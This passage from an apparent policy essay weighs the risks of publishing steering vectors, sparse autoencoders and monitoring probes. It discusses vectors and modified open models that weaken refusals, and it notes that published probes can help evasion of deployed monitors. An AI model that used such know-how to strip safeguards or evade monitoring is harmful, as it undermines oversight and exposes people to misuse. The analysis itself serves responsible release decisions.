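The timing doesn't settle the question either. Uploads were already increasing in mid-2023, before the research on refusal. They grew fastest in the second half of 2024, so the research may have had an influence, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also links surges to the release of new open models. To isolate the effect of sharing, someone would have to compare how soon modified copies appeared for similar models with and without a published vector. Neither the study nor NPR attempted this.

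### How much risk one more file adds

The main argument for publishing a steering vector is that its marginal risk, the harm that publication adds, is small because anyone with the model's weights and suitable examples can compute a similar vector. Critics reply that ready-made files lower the skill and cost required, so more people will attempt misuse.

Which side is right depends on what is already public. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open model. Of these, 50 could compute a steering vector themselves, 200 (including those 50) could use a downloaded one, and 900 (including those 200) could run a copy of the model that someone else had modified. If no modified copy is public, publishing the vector raises the number of people who can misuse the model from 50 to 200. If one is public, 900 people can already misuse the model, and publishing the vector adds nobody.

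Modified copies of popular models tend to appear quickly. Within about a month of the release of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3, a start-up was offering a version without many of its safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that modifying a model used to take a senior data scientist but now takes only a laptop costing about $400.

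The critics are therefore right that convenience matters, but the options that have become convenient are modified models and the software for making them. A vector is harder to use than a modified model because the user has to add it at the right layer and strength while the model runs. A published vector also adds less as it becomes easier to modify a model without one.

The marginal-risk argument is weaker for a model that few people have tried to modify, such as a new model or one specialised in biology, because a published steering vector could be the first easy way to weaken its safeguards. Vectors can sometimes be mapped from one model to another, so an author should also consider related models.

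The argument that similar material is already public can justify every release in a long series. If ten files each make misuse slightly easier, each author can truthfully say their own file added little, even though the ten together made misuse much easier. An author who makes this argument should therefore also ask whether the new file makes the next step easier for someone else, for instance by removing the need to find examples or tune the steering strength.

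Publishing a vector also has less benefit when it is easy to recompute. If a researcher can recompute it in an hour, withholding it delays them by an hour. For a vector whose main effect is to weaken safeguards, publishing usually adds little risk and little benefit, so it seems sensible to leave the file out unless other people need it to check an important result.

By contrast, releasing a suite of SAEs probably helps research much more than it helps misuse, because few groups could rebuild the suite and it steers models less well than methods that need less compute.

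All these judgements rest on thin evidence. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much risk even whole open models add compared with closed ones. They also read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open language models or model families, and found published tests of how the model behaves after deliberate tampering only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. An author who wants to know how much a vector adds to the existing risk will therefore usually have no published baseline for comparison.

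### How authors answer the misuse question

Many machine-learning papers include a conference checklist on which authors state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk. The safeguards suggested in the guidelines include usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters.

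Authors who work on SAEs tend to answer N/A because they see little danger in the files. Korznikov and colleagues write that their SAEs and code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states, "Our model is not high risk of misuse." *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its SAEs as attached to small and medium-sized models, "with no demonstrated dual-use risk", where "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. Delisle and Tan also answer N/A, because their work introduces no high-risk models or data.

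Papers on steering more often base the answer on the type of thing they release:

| Paper | Reason for answering N/A |
|---|---|
| *Angular Steering* (2025) | it releases no data or models, and "hence poses no such risks" |
| *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) | "The release consists of steering code" |
| *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) | no new pretrained models or scraped datasets; harmful examples appear only to illustrate safety findings, under a content warning |
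| Chen, Vyas and colleagues | "This paper's topic seems unrelated to this" |

These eight papers are only a few examples, not a survey of the field, and N/A may well be the right answer for all of them. But most of the reasons in the table would apply equally to a vector made to weaken safeguards, since it is neither a pretrained model nor a dataset. The question was evidently not written with small add-ons in mind, and it gives people who release them little reason to test for misuse.

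*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, answers "yes" and uses a more helpful standard. It releases only safe refusals and harmless reasoning, and withholds harmful prompts and any checkpoint that would "amplify harm beyond their base models". An author could apply the same test to a vector by measuring how often the model answers harmful requests without the vector and with it, at both positive and negative α. The test is worth running even on a vector for tone or style, because steering meant to be harmless can weaken safeguards.

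*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) discusses misuse in the most detail. In its experiments, one AI agent pressed another to reveal a secret, such as a password, and a probe tried to detect when the second agent was about to give in. On new test conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. The paper releases all its prompts, transcripts and scoring code because the secrets are fake, earlier work had already described the persuasion tactics, and the results give defenders new advice. That advice includes blocking protected values when an agent tries to send them, whatever the probe's score.

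Publishing a probe that monitors a deployed system may help people evade the probe. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* acknowledges this risk for its own probes. Its reasons for publishing them anyway are convincing for an experiment with fake passwords, but they don't apply to a company's live monitor, which protects something real.

More probes may soon be in that position. Hollinsworth and colleagues strongly recommend using probes to monitor any deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking abilities. A company that follows this advice could train a probe on public examples and private ones from its own traffic, then keep the weights and threshold secret. It could still publish error rates so that outsiders can judge how well the monitor works.

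### What hosts and legislators require

Hosting sites have rules that could apply to some artifacts, though most of the rules concern other problems. ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms and tracks changes to them, reproduces part of Hugging Face's content policy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The May 2026 version bans malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, and makes such content subject to immediate action. The ban clearly covers a file that steals passwords when someone opens it, but may not cover an ordinary vector that makes a model refuse less often.

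According to ConductAtlas, another part of the policy requires people to take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate harmful material. Its analysis links this duty to child sexual exploitation and support for terrorism. A vector that removes all refusals arguably falls under this rule, because the steered model might produce either kind of material. But thousands of modified models remain on the site, so Hugging Face either reads the rule more narrowly or doesn't enforce it consistently.

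According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face may also restrict content outside its listed categories if it sees a new machine-learning risk, but the clause that allows this sets out no criteria or procedure. An author therefore can't know in advance how the company would treat an unusual vector. Hugging Face wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that machine-learning artifacts are harder to moderate than static content because judging their risks takes in-depth analysis. It preferred to let authors and users resolve disputes in public discussions and to intervene only when necessary.

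GitHub, where many authors put their code, forbids projects that are designed for or promote the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. GitHub could therefore accept a steering vector presented as part of a safety study but remove the same vector if someone advertised it for making abuse material.

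Rules are hard to enforce even when they clearly apply. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their policies. Removing 20 accounts would affect almost 86% of the downloads in the 2025 study, but users could upload the same files from new accounts or move to another site. The developer of one modification tool told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms took modified models down. He argued that restricting such models to powerful people would make existing power structures permanent.

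Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models in late April 2026, and one of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available the models were. NPR reported no new law as a result. Few rules currently deal directly with the decision to publish a vector.

### Choosing how to release an artifact

Authors can choose among several levels of access:

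| Option | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | no misuse directly, though outsiders can find faults | any use of the file | none |
| Data or recipe only | use by people who can't train the artifact | recomputation by people who can | exact scores are harder to reproduce; few can afford to rebuild an SAE suite |
| Gated download | anonymous and casual downloads | an approved user sharing the file | waiting, paperwork and possible exclusion of independent researchers |
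| Hosted access | copying the file; the host can also filter requests or end access | recomputation, if the model is open | users can't inspect the weights, retrain the artifact or test it on new models |
| Delay | misuse before a fix or defence is ready | misuse afterwards | the model may be outdated by the time the file appears |

A full release cannot be reversed. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month, because people already had copies. A published vector, or published examples for making one, cannot be withdrawn either, so an author who is unsure should start with restricted access and widen it later.

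Releasing only the data works well for probes, as with the FIBS dataset, because users have to train a probe for their own model anyway. It offers less protection against misuse of a vector that weakens safeguards, since anyone with modest skill can recreate the vector from the examples. Discussing efforts to make models resist tampering, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether needing training data hinders attackers much. If the examples are themselves dangerous, publishing them could be worse than publishing the vector.

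To download a gated file, users must log in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for the author's approval. The author then knows who has the file and can warn them about a fault. But any approved user can upload a copy elsewhere. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third-party copies of language models on Hugging Face often don't require the login that the original does. Gating therefore suits an artifact that would be awkward to circulate widely, but not one that would be dangerous if even one malicious user had it.

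Hosted access gives the owner the most control. The user sends text to a server, which runs the model with the artifact and returns the result. Goodfire describes three safeguards it put in place before releasing Ember, its hosted steering service. It removed latents associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour, it filters user inputs and model outputs, and it lets safety researchers apply for access to the removed latents.

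Goodfire's approach is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on correct descriptions of the latents. A latent with a harmless description could still affect refusals, so the filter on the model's output is an important second check. Removing latents from the service also provides little protection if the full SAE is available elsewhere. The researchers who most need the removed latents, such as those studying how steering can go wrong, need Goodfire's approval to use them.

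Delaying publication is most useful when someone can use the time. If a researcher finds a weakness in a company's probe, the company can retrain the probe before the details are published. Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open model, so delaying a vector for that model only postpones any misuse and uses up much of the time in which the vector is useful. A short delay might still give the developer time to test whether the next version has the same weakness.

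Authors can combine these options. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for whole models, starting with a small group of testers and expanding if no serious problem appears. Before releasing an SAE suite to everyone, authors could have a few outside groups look for latents that strongly affect dangerous behaviour, beginning with those most active on harmful requests. The technical reports that Casper and colleagues reviewed don't mention staged release, so artifact authors have few examples to follow.

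Researchers can also publish a harmless version of a dangerous artifact. Ahlers and colleagues released their "Hello World" SAEs, which gives other researchers real tampered files for developing detectors without giving anyone a working exploit. Researchers studying harmful steering could similarly publish a vector for an unusual but harmless behaviour, as long as the method doesn't depend on the behaviour being harmful.

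Full release is the sensible default for most SAEs and research probes on open models, because the added risk is probably small and restrictions would make replication harder. It is better to keep a live monitor private and publish its error rates. Someone who makes a vector that weakens safeguards can share the file only with researchers who need to check the results, and still publish what the vector did at each strength, how it affected refusals and which defences worked. Casper and colleagues argue that managing the risks of open models requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.
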